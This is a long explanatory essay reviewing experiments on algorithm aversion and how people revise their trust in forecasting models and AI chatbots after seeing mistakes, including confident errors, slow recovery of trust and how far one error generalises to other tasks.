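The smaller of the two experiments with states, which had 410 participants, gave weaker results. Confidence in the model was 3.40 in the control group and 3.34 among people who had seen only its forecasts. People who had seen both forecasters bet on the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, with a p-value of 0.030. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if seeing the model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) But this result is fragile, because the p-value rose to 0.111 when Dietvorst and colleagues left out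 the seven people who had not seen the model win.

Dietvorst and colleagues also report that they had found weaker results in similar studies before this one. To check that the finding was not due to chance, they ran their largest experiment, which repeated a smaller one with about 250 people in each group instead of 100. Of those who had not seen the model's forecasts, 57% bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a million. Still, the difference is 14 percentage points, and many people bet on the model even after seeing it err, while many others rejected it without having seen its forecasts.

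Independent evidence is mixed. Jung and Seiter repeated the paper's largest experiment in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, according to *Replication report resources*, from the same course notes. The notes describe this as the paper's only published replication. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisors they did not know, but relied on them differently when they were familiar with the advisors and had seen them err.

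However, *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) did not find the expected drop. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's level to decide how high to stack sandbags. Everyone received the same advice, but half the participants thought it came from an algorithm and half from a human expert. The advice in the first round was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The advice in the other nine rounds was good. Participants showed no aversion to the algorithm immediately after the bad advice, and in later rounds the weight given to its advice rose more than the weight given to the expert's. Over the whole experiment, the average weight was 0.40 for the algorithm's advice and 0.31 for the expert's.

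With only 87 participants, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But it was a fairer test than the original in one respect, because the algorithm and the human made exactly the same mistake. Participants also saw the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods next to each forecast, which gave them reason to treat the bad advice as an exception. And they could move part of the way towards the advice. Someone whose weight of advice drops from 0.5 to 0.4 after a mistake is still using the advisor, but if people must either follow the advice completely or ignore it, a small loss of confidence can make them abandon the advisor. *Not So Averse After All* also replaces the usual test, in which people must give up their own forecast to use the algorithm's.

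### Before a mistake, people often prefer the algorithm

Four years after *Algorithm Aversion*, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looks like the opposite result. Participants received identical advice but were told it came either from an algorithm or from other people. When 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, the average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. For forecasts of songs' chart positions it was 0.37 and 0.21, and for guesses about who would find whom attractive it was 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

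Despite this preference, participants in another experiment gave too little weight to both algorithmic and human advice, and the shortfall was larger for the algorithm. The algorithm combined the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person. Logg and colleagues calculate that participants should have adopted the combined guess outright and moved halfway towards the single person's. On average, they moved 34% of the way towards the combined guess and 24% of the way towards the person's.

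The two papers are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had Dietvorst's control groups, which either preferred the model or split fairly evenly. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although it is about how people react after seeing one err. A user may therefore favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after a visible mistake. However, most of Logg's experiments measured how far people moved towards advice, so method accounts for part of the difference between the two papers.

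People's confidence in their own judgment also matters. Logg and colleagues reused the control condition from the experiments with states, in which nobody sees any forecasts before choosing. They found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found something similar when they made the bonus easier to earn by paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. Participants were more confident in themselves than under the stricter rules (3.20 instead of 2.67) and about as confident in the model, and fewer of them bet on the model. So a person who abandons an AI after a mistake may think no worse of it than others do, but have a higher opinion of the alternative.

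Experts may give an algorithm's advice little weight even before they see it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, including forecasts of world events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. An experienced lawyer who ignores a chatbot after it makes a mistake may have been ignoring it already.

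The kind of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and colleagues, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held, and humans by 0.50 where either failed. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales but are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even though it has proved at least as good as people at that.

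Coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how personal the task was, so the results are more direct evidence of which tasks go with aversion than of what individuals were thinking. The preference for AI was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. The two conditions concern the task rather than what changes when someone sees an error. However, a mistake can make an AI seem less capable than a human and so remove one of the conditions for preferring it. This explanation fits the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which confidence in the model fell to about the level of confidence in the human. It does not fit their largest experiment, in which people bet against the model even though they still thought it was better.

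### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

Dietvorst and colleagues tested one proposed cause, that people know algorithms will make some errors but believe a human might get everything right. In every group they asked, people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. In the largest experiment, 63% of the participants who thought this bet on the model if they had not seen its forecasts, compared with 55% if they had. A belief in human perfection cannot explain this drop, because these participants did not hold that belief.

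Another version holds that people expect near-perfection from machines and are shocked when they don't get it. The control group's hope of 30 exact rankings out of 50 fits this. But in the smaller experiment with states, people who had seen the model's forecasts said on average that it had performed almost exactly as they expected (2.99 and 3.11 on a scale from 1, much worse, to 5, much better). They may have revised their memory of what they expected, and aversion was also weakest in this experiment. Leffrang and colleagues predicted that people would react more strongly to an algorithm's error because they expected more of it, but found no such reaction. High expectations probably explain part of the loss of confidence, but there is little evidence that they make people choose the worse forecaster.

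### Do people think machines cannot learn?

Forgiving a person more readily than a machine would make sense if only the person learns from mistakes. In four of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants rated the model as better than the human forecaster at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. They rated the human as better at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.67 and 3.91 on a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant the human was much better. These questions were exploratory, and the answers do not show that this belief caused anyone's choice.

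*Watch Me Improve* tested the cause more directly by showing people that an advisor could learn. This offset the effect of familiarity, so people no longer treated familiar algorithms and familiar humans differently after a mistake. People seem to treat algorithms differently at least partly because they believe machines can't learn, and changing that belief can help.

The belief that people can learn from mistakes may not justify favouring the human. A fixed statistical model does not improve, but the people competing with it hardly improved either. In the experiment in which everyone saw both forecasters, participants' average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterwards, even though they had seen the true result after each of their 15 practice forecasts. The model's error was about 22.6 throughout. A person's ability to learn is a reason to forgive a mistake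 only if the person has had time and useful feedback, and can improve enough to match the model.

### Is the algorithm judged as the unconventional choice?

People may also be harsher on whatever departs from normal practice, which in most experiments has been the algorithm. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this with 1,199 participants and two invented scenarios. In one, a college wanted to predict which applicants would fail to graduate. Some participants read that the college had used a human admissions officer for ten years, and that about 85% of colleges did the same and depended on such officers. Others read the equivalent about a computer program. Everyone then learned that either the human or the program had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. In the other scenario, a human analyst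 or a program missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned the organisation should be, both from 1 to 6, and recommended either humans or algorithms for the next five years. The table gives the average of the two ratings and the share who recommended the side that had just failed:

| Scenario and usual method | Severity: human erred | Severity: algorithm erred | Recommended humans after a human error | Recommended algorithms after an algorithm's error |
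|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, usually human | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, usually algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, usually human | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, usually algorithm | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

When humans were the usual method, about half of the participants stayed with the human after a failure, and very few stayed with the algorithm. Describing the algorithm as the usual method removed this difference in the admissions scenario and reversed it in the loudspeaker scenario. People still rated the algorithm's error as more serious in both scenarios, but the gap narrowed, partly because they judged the human's error more harshly. In admissions, the gap narrowed mostly for this reason, as the rating of the human's error rose by 0.37 while the rating of the algorithm's fell by only 0.10.

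The recommendations are not obviously irrational. As Tariq and colleagues acknowledge, replacing an established method can be costly, and participants may have assumed that a method used for ten years must work reasonably well. In Bayesian terms, the established method's long history justifies a stronger prior, so one bad test should lower the estimate of its reliability less. Participants also didn't know how the other option would have done on the same test. It is harder to defend rating the same error as more serious because an algorithm made it, unless one thinks an algorithm is more likely to repeat it.

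Both scenarios were hypothetical, and Tariq and colleagues had not registered their plans in advance. Participants faced no penalty for recommending the wrong method, and telling them that 85% of an industry used a method may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Still, the effect on recommendations was very large, which suggests that some of the apparent dislike of machines is reluctance to depart from normal practice.

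### Letting people adjust the forecast

The best-known remedy is to give people some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast the scores of 20 real students on a standardised maths test. They all learned beforehand that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

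People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average. Although people often make a model's forecasts worse by adjusting them, participants who had the option were more accurate overall and earned more, because far fewer of them relied on their own forecasts alone. In the paper's later experiments, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people used the model. Being able to adjust the forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred, and made them more willing to keep using it. In the long run, people did better with a limit on their adjustments than without one.

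*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* repeated the test and also found that people were much less averse to an algorithm when they could change its results, even by a few per cent. Letting them influence what went into the algorithm reduced their aversion much less.

In these experiments, people were right to rely more on the model because it forecast better than they did. But being allowed to change a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, and the same option might well make people more willing to use a bad model. Someone who wants users to rely on an AI appropriately would need to know whether the AI is more accurate than its users before letting them change its forecasts.

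### How much of this applies to chatbots?

It is uncertain how far these results apply to chatbots. Dietvorst's models gave numerical forecasts of things nobody could predict exactly, such as a student's later success, so some error was inevitable. A chatbot that cites a nonexistent case makes a different kind of mistake, one that most human lawyers would never make. Tariq and colleagues suggest repeating their work with people who actually use an AI chatbot.

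People turn away from a chatbot that keeps making visible mistakes, as students did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues when they saw the right answers. But the experiment had no human advisor for comparison, and a person who had been wrong as often might have lost just as much influence. A sharp drop in influence also doesn't show bias against AI when the chatbot has been wrong every time.

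Attitudes are also changing. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants, found that consumers were, on average, slightly averse to AI. It concludes that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. A result from 2015 is therefore weak evidence about how today's chatbot users will react.

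If convention matters, users should be more forgiving where chatbots are already a normal tool. A lawyer whose whole firm uses a chatbot may keep using it after a false citation that would have made an early adopter stop. In the Pew survey, more people used chatbots to search for information than for medical advice. So even setting aside the higher stakes, a wrong answer about a medicine may damage trust more than an equally wrong one about a train timetable. Medical advice is also more personal, which should widen the difference.

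Chatbots may also escape some of the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues observed, because users can edit an answer, use only part of it or ask for another. That is far more control than the adjustment of a few percentiles that raised the share of people choosing the model from 32% to 76%. A chatbot that accepts a correction and rewrites its answer can also seem to have learned from the mistake, even if it would repeat it in the next conversation. To test whether people forgive a person but abandon a chatbot, researchers would need to have both give the same wrong answers, show users that the answers were wrong, and then measure how much users rely on each. Recording users' beliefs after every answer would help, because a single rating at the end cannot separate a reaction to one mistake from an opinion formed over 15 forecasts.

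## Do people revise their trust too much or too little?

Biswas and colleagues recorded users' beliefs after every answer and found that these beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the counting rule requires. This is hard to reconcile with the forecasting experiments, in which many people avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes.

The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. A script made the AI right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and participants had to discover these rates for themselves. Each task had ten rounds, making 7,200 rounds across all participants. In each round, participants either answered the question or let the AI answer it. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer next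 to the correct one, so every AI mistake was visible. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

### How far should a belief have moved?

To build their benchmark, Biswas and colleagues took each participant's opening belief about the AI on a task and worked out its prior strength from the two what-if questions. They then used the counting rule to calculate how much the belief should change after each answer. These changes shrink as evidence builds up. The false citation that lowered the lawyer's belief from 90% to 82% would have lowered it by only 4.7 percentage points if it had come after nine more right answers.

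The researchers then used a slope to compare people's changes of belief with those the rule prescribed. A slope of 1 means people moved as far as the rule prescribed, less than 1 means they reacted too little, and more than 1 means they reacted too much. The slope was 0.52 across the 3,430 changes left after the strictest checks on the what-if replies. Looser checks kept up to 6,560 changes and gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49.

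Whether a reaction is too small depends on the strength of the prior. When Biswas and colleagues raised the prior strength they assumed from 5 to 20, the slope rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. But they needed an assumed value for only about a third of the sets of ten rounds and relied on participants' answers for the rest, so this check does not show what would happen if those answers were wrong.

The replies used as the benchmark may well have been wrong. People who imagine a mistake may expect to react more strongly than they do when one occurs. A slope of 0.5 would then mean that they revised their trust less than they had predicted, not that they neglected the evidence. Careless replies would also lower the slope, because random errors in a benchmark weaken its measured relationship with behavior. Both possibilities suggest that people learned somewhat better than the slope implies.

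Learning at half speed also reduces accuracy less than one might expect. Suppose a participant starts the grammar task believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, with a prior strength of 10, and then sees it get three out of ten answers right. The counting rule lowers the estimate to 50%, while giving each answer half its proper weight lowers it to 57%. Both estimates are far above the true figure of 30%, mainly because ten answers are too few to overturn a fairly firm opinion.

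Slow learning alone does not produce lasting distrust. Halving the weight of every answer has the same effect as doubling the prior strength, so someone who starts at 90% trust still needs only nine right answers to return to 90% after a mistake. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a user who sees a chatbot invent something once may go on underrating it after many correct answers. For that to happen, the user would have to give the mistake more weight than the rule allows, or give each correct answer less weight than the mistake.

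### Most reports did not move at all

In August 2026, the same researchers reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that few reactions matched the average. After 67.3% of answers, participants reported exactly the same belief as before, and after another 9% they changed it by less than five points. Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.95, compared with 0.49 overall.

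A lack of new information does not explain the unchanged reports, because someone following the counting rule would have repeated the previous figure only about 5% of the time. Reports were also more likely to change when an answer was more surprising, such as a mistake by an AI the participant had thought very reliable.

The slope of 0.95 is calculated only from the reports that moved, which leaves out all the weakest reactions, so it doesn't show that people either ignore an answer or learn from it almost perfectly. Suppose a user at 70% should come down by three points after each of three mistakes, to 67%, 64% and 61%. If the user does exactly this in private but only ever sets the slider to a multiple of ten, the three reports will be 70, 60 and 60. Two of these show no change, and the other shows a drop more than three times as large as it should be. A second user who ignores the first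 and third mistakes and overreacts to the second would give the same three reports.

The reanalysis therefore can't settle whether people failed to learn or failed to report what they had learned. Rounding probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because it makes some steps too large and others too small. In the example, the reports fall by ten points when the belief falls by nine, so rounding hardly affects the average. At least part of the shortfall must come from a real failure to learn or a reluctance to touch the slider. Participants had to report a belief 30 times, and according to the reanalysis, they may have left the slider alone because they were tired or had too little incentive to report small changes.

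Some participants never changed their report within a task, and their stated beliefs stayed an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy. For everyone else, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1 over a task. The two groups had seen equally surprising answers. The first group may have failed to learn, or they may have learned and left the slider where it was. Either would produce the same figures.

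Participants who never changed their reported trust on one task also tended not to change it on others. When a participant's reports on two of the three tasks were best described as constant, so were the reports on the third 82% of the time, compared with 11% when neither of the other two fit that description. Either stubbornness or a dislike of sliders would produce this pattern. Scores for AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not help predict whose reports would stay constant.

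People's choices could separate the two explanations. Someone who leaves the slider at 80 but stops letting the AI answer after it makes mistakes has learned without reporting it. The experiment recorded these choices, but the reanalysis leaves modeling them together with the reported beliefs to future work.

There is weak evidence that mistakes affect trust more than successes do. Participants were somewhat more likely to change their report after a mistake than after an equally surprising right answer. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news fit best in 26% of the sets of ten rounds, second only to a model in which nothing changes, which fit best in 36%. But when the researchers generated artificial data from the good-and-bad-news model, their method identified that model only 40% of the time. Participants may also have changed their reports less often after right answers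 because people who already rate an AI near 100 have little room to raise their rating.

### When nobody confirms the mistake

Participants in the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues judged 160 faces and never learned anyone's true age, so they could suspect the AI of a mistake but not confirm it. The researchers counted a round as a likely case of suspicion if the participant was at least 90% sure of an answer, received the opposite recommendation from the AI, and then changed that confidence by no more than five points. The participant also had to have followed the AI's advice at least a little in some earlier round. About 5% of rounds (3,122) met these conditions.

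On the photograph after an apparent mistake, participants changed their estimate after seeing the AI's recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other rounds. The apparent mistake seems to have halved the AI's influence. However, participants counted as having seen a mistake only if they had disregarded the AI's advice, so people who disregard most advice were bound to be overrepresented among them.

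Kovach and colleagues therefore compared participants with themselves, adjusting for the round and for how closely the next recommendation matched the participant's own view. The difference then shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The average size of the changes did not clearly differ either. A third measure, how far participants moved towards the AI's recommendation, still fell by 0.7 points from an average of about seven (p = 0.021). One such result among three measures is weak evidence, particularly as the researchers had not planned this analysis.

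This does not prove that people forgive an AI for its mistakes, because nobody asked participants whether they thought the AI had made one. The analysis also looked only at the next photograph, so it would miss a gradual loss of trust. By the end, participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy thought it was right 67% of the time, nine points below its actual accuracy. One possible reason is that people without feedback judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them. These participants' own first answers were wrong more often than the AI's recommendations, so many of the AI's apparent mistakes must have been theirs.

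People also report very different reactions in everyday use. Ryser and colleagues asked 187 ChatGPT users in December 2024 and January 2025 how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of these users, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. As with the belief reports, an average would describe these answers poorly.

The 49% probably overstates how many people had seen a mistake without changing their trust, because only 68% of the users said they had encountered a hallucination. If all the others reported unchanged trust, only about a quarter of the people who had encountered one reported the same. The 31% is doubtful too, because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, and some of them seem to have lost trust when they saw it. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

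Someone who already expects a chatbot to invent things has little reason to trust it less when it does, so unchanged trust is not always a failure to learn. One participant, for example, had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Lower trust also does not always lead to less use. Another participant had become a bit suspicious but did not use ChatGPT any less. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the sample came from a university's own channels, LinkedIn and email, and people were recalling their reactions.

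### Confident mistakes and slow recovery

Confident mistakes seem to be especially damaging to trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* with a betting game of 60 questions. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision, and then learned whether the AI had been right. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

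For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence tended to be higher when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). A second group saw the same thing except on questions 11 to 15, where the AI was always wrong but at least 70% confident. For a third group, the AI was right on all five of those questions but at most 40% confident.

The control group bet seven cents on average, and the group that saw the confident mistakes bet five. That group also became worse at telling when the AI was right, judging 78% of answers correctly, versus 89% in the control group. The hesitant right answers did less harm. After question 15, the control group won 5.2 cents per question, the group that saw hesitant right answers won 4.2, and the group that saw confident mistakes won 4.0.

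The experiment compares confident mistakes with hesitant right answers, not with hesitant mistakes. But the control group saw many hesitant mistakes, since its AI was wrong about 18 times in 60 questions, and the group's bets still went up over time. A hesitant mistake confirms that the confidence figure is informative, while a confident one undermines the figure people were using to sort good answers from bad. The lawyer who finds an invented case in a fluent, assured answer likewise can no longer treat an assured tone as a sign that a citation is real. Some of the damage in the experiment may still have come from the run of five errors rather than the false confidence.

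Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes, always starting at question 11. The winnings in the table are from question 19 onwards:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Answers judged correctly after question 40 | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
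| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident mistake lowered bets by an estimated 0.5 cents, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Three mistakes lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, and both drops were clear. One mistake may still have an effect, since its estimated drop is more than a third of the drop after five. Seven or nine mistakes did not lower bets any further. One possible reason is that people were betting on their own verdict, so someone who had worked out that high confidence now meant a wrong answer could bet against the AI without hesitation.

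Bets barely recovered. After question 40, people who had seen five confident mistakes still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 in the control group, even though they had seen at least 25 ordinary answers since the last of those mistakes. They judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as the control group. If a lost bet costs as much as a won bet earns, anyone who is right 90% of the time can expect to win most by betting the full ten cents. Both groups were therefore too cautious, but the group that had seen the confident mistakes was more so, which suggests that its trust returned too slowly.

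On a charitable reading, users have some reason to hold back even when the AI is behaving well again, because five sudden wrong answers in a row, after ten ordinary ones, showed them that it can change without warning. The lawyer held back for a similar reason on suspecting that the firm had bought the worse edition of its research tool. But 45 ordinary answers are a lot of evidence that the bad spell is over.

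Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues found people could work better with an AI whose stated confidence did not match its accuracy. That earlier study did not follow users over time, so it would have missed the slow recovery.

### Early mistakes and repeated ones

Under the counting rule, a mistake has the same effect on the final estimate whether it comes early or late. People may instead give extra weight to what they saw first or last, and psychologists have found both patterns in other settings.

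There is little evidence on whether early mistakes affect trust in AI advice more than late ones. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues changed their reports after 36 or 37% of the first three answers in a task, and after about 29 to 33% of later ones. This might mean that first impressions last. The same pattern would also appear if people followed the counting rule but ignored small steps, since the steps get smaller, or if they got tired. The researchers placed the AI's mistakes at random among the ten rounds, so their data could show whether people who saw the mistakes early ended up with a lower opinion than people who saw them late, but neither of their papers makes that comparison. Dhuliawala and colleagues always introduced the confident mistakes at the same point, so their experiment cannot answer the question.

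Slightly more evidence exists on whether it matters if an advisor repeats the same mistake, although it comes from a robot, not a chatbot. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up and carried on as if it had. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each of the three failures once.

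Trust averaged 6.66 on a seven-point scale after the first puzzle, in which nothing went wrong, and 5.69 after the first failure. It stayed at roughly that level through two more failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention an earlier study by Nesset and colleagues that also found the sharpest drop after the first failure. One would expect roughly this pattern from people who start out assuming that a robot works, since they learn the most from the first failure. However, the robot acknowledged two of its three failures and apologised for them, which may have kept trust from falling further. Participants gave no ratings after the third and fifth puzzles, which went smoothly, so the experiment does not show whether trust recovered between failures.

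The paper's abstract states that repeated failures of one kind reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varied failures did, but the detailed results do not support this for trust. Trust ratings after the second failure rose slightly among people who saw the same failure again and fell slightly among the others, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.36). People who had seen two different failures rated the robot's intelligence lower than people who had seen the same failure twice did, but this difference was barely significant and was gone after the third failure. With only 18 people in one group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on trust.

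There is good reason to expect such an effect, because a user who has seen the same fault twice can start to predict it and work around it, while two different faults suggest that there may be others. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe studies in which people, including professional dancers working with an unpredictable robot and logistics staff using an AI planning system, came to trust imperfect systems more over time because they had learned what to expect. The lawyer who finds two invented citations has reason to look up every citation, but if one of the two errors is a wrong deadline instead, the lawyer has reason to wonder what else is wrong.

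### Why slow revision can still end in abandonment

The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are consistent with the finding that beliefs change slowly. People who had seen the model's forecasts still expected more of it than it delivered, so their opinion had fallen too little, yet fewer of them bet on it. A small drop in someone's opinion of an advisor can change their choice if it makes them expect the other advisor to do better.

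Suppose ten lawyers all think that a chatbot is right about deadlines 90% of the time and that a colleague is right 85% of the time. The chatbot then makes a mistake that should lower their estimate of it to 82%. If all ten move half as far as they should, to 86%, they all keep using the chatbot. If five move the whole way and five don't move at all, the average is still 86%, but five lawyers switch to the colleague. And if the colleague is right 87% of the time, all ten switch in the first case, even though they revised only half as much as they should have. The average change in belief is therefore a poor guide to how many people will stop using an advisor, which depends on how many were already close to switching and how unevenly they reacted.

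Results also depend on how an experiment lets people respond. An all-or-nothing choice, like the one Dietvorst's participants faced, can lead people to abandon an advisor completely after a small loss of confidence. In the betting game, by contrast, people could stake five cents instead of seven. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues chose again in every round whether to let the AI answer, and their choices followed their beliefs only loosely. By my estimate, a 20-point drop in belief went with a fall in the chance of letting the AI answer from, say, 50% to about 41%, so the averages show no single threshold at which people stopped relying on it. Individuals could still have sharp thresholds if these varied from person to person, because averaging them would produce a smooth decline.

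Whether people notice the mistakes also matters. Dietvorst's participants saw every error in the practice forecasts they were shown. But someone who has noticed only two of a chatbot's ten mistakes may seem to react too little to its real error rate, even though their reaction to those two may be correct or even too strong.

The last of these explanations has the most direct experimental support. Jones and colleagues varied whether students saw the right answers, and a chatbot's record clearly affected later reliance only among students who saw them. The evidence on all-or-nothing choices is less direct. More people used a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts, but that option gave them both a feeling of control and a choice between full reliance and none, and either could be the reason. None of the experiments here tests the threshold explanation. Testing it would require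 knowing how each person rated both the AI and the alternative just before and just after a mistake.

Thresholds cannot explain everything. In Dietvorst's largest experiment, most people who had seen the model err bet against it, even though on average they still thought it was better.

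## How far should one mistake count against other tasks and other AIs?

The lawyer who found a false citation still needs to know the deadline for an appeal. The counting rule treats every answer as equally likely to be wrong, so it would lower the estimate of the AI's accuracy on deadlines as much as on citations. That is right only if an AI that does badly on citations also tends to do badly on deadlines.

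Take the research tool with two editions again, where one mistake lowered the lawyer's estimate from 92% to 79%. Suppose the mistake was a false citation. If the same edition also works out deadlines, the estimate for deadlines should fall just as far. If a separate program works them out, and the lawyer started with the same opinion of that program, the estimate should stay at 92%. A lawyer who thinks these two arrangements equally likely should lower it to 85%. In general, when the two estimates start out equal:

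change for the other task = q × change for the task with the mistake

Here q is the probability that the same hidden fault affects both tasks. For people, q is often high when the skills are related. For example, someone who can't add fractions is unlikely to be good at algebra. An AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, so experience with people is a poor guide to q for an AI.

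### Easy for people, hard for models

The best current models still make mistakes that few people would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer, often in about a minute. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups of four near-copies that differed in details such as names or layout, and each model answered every question six times.

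The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries averaged 86%. If errors had been spread randomly across tries, that chance would have been about 60%, so the errors must have been concentrated on particular questions. Error rates in everyday use may well be lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

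An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image. Across all 18 models, accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics and rule-following to 83% on vision. People working with only pen and paper did better on vision (84%) than on mathematics and rule-following (76%). They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Over 19 narrower categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64.

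The choice of questions may exaggerate this contrast. Models seldom fail at mathematics, so the researchers may have had to write trickier mathematics questions to make one fail, which would also have lowered people's scores. Even so, a model that miscounts the mugs may be excellent at logic, and a person who knew only about the miscount would probably not guess that.

A mistake is also weak evidence about nearly identical questions. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four such questions, it usually missed only one and got the other three right on all six tries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of getting a whole group right, compared with 77.4% if its errors on the four questions had been unrelated. Models did often repeat an error when they saw exactly the same question again. So a user who sees an AI fail twice on one question has found a persistent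 fault, but it may be much narrower than it looks. The lawyer who gets a wrong deadline for a case with a court holiday should try a few other holidays before concluding that the chatbot gets them all wrong.

### Judging an AI like a student

People tend to treat silly mistakes as especially strong evidence of incompetence, which makes sense when they are judging other people. Suppose a strong student gets 96% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 80% and 20%. The weak student is five times as likely to miss an easy question (20% against 4%), but only twice as likely to miss a hard one (80% against 40%). If you start out thinking a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, you should be 83% sure the student is weak after a mistake on an easy question, but only 67% sure after a mistake on a hard one.

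Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, which they call human projection. They gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by how many people got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got 82% right and did about equally well on easy and hard questions. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers overrated it on the easiest questions, expecting it to get about 90% right, and underrated it on the hardest, expecting about 65%.

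Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's answers, learned whether it was right, and revised their estimate for a different, hard question. The estimate fell further if ChatGPT had missed an easy question than if it had missed a hard one, by about five percentage points in the paper's regression. Among participants judging a person, the gap was about 11 points, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The gap for ChatGPT was larger when its answer was right. Success on a hard question raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. The larger risk in this experiment was therefore that an impressive answer would make people expect too much.

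ChatGPT's 2023 scores are a poor guide to today's models. The more lasting finding is that people relied on how hard questions are for humans where this had no bearing on the AI's results. Their guess was reasonable, since nobody had told them how ChatGPT's errors were distributed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found the same tendency with choices instead of test questions. When participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

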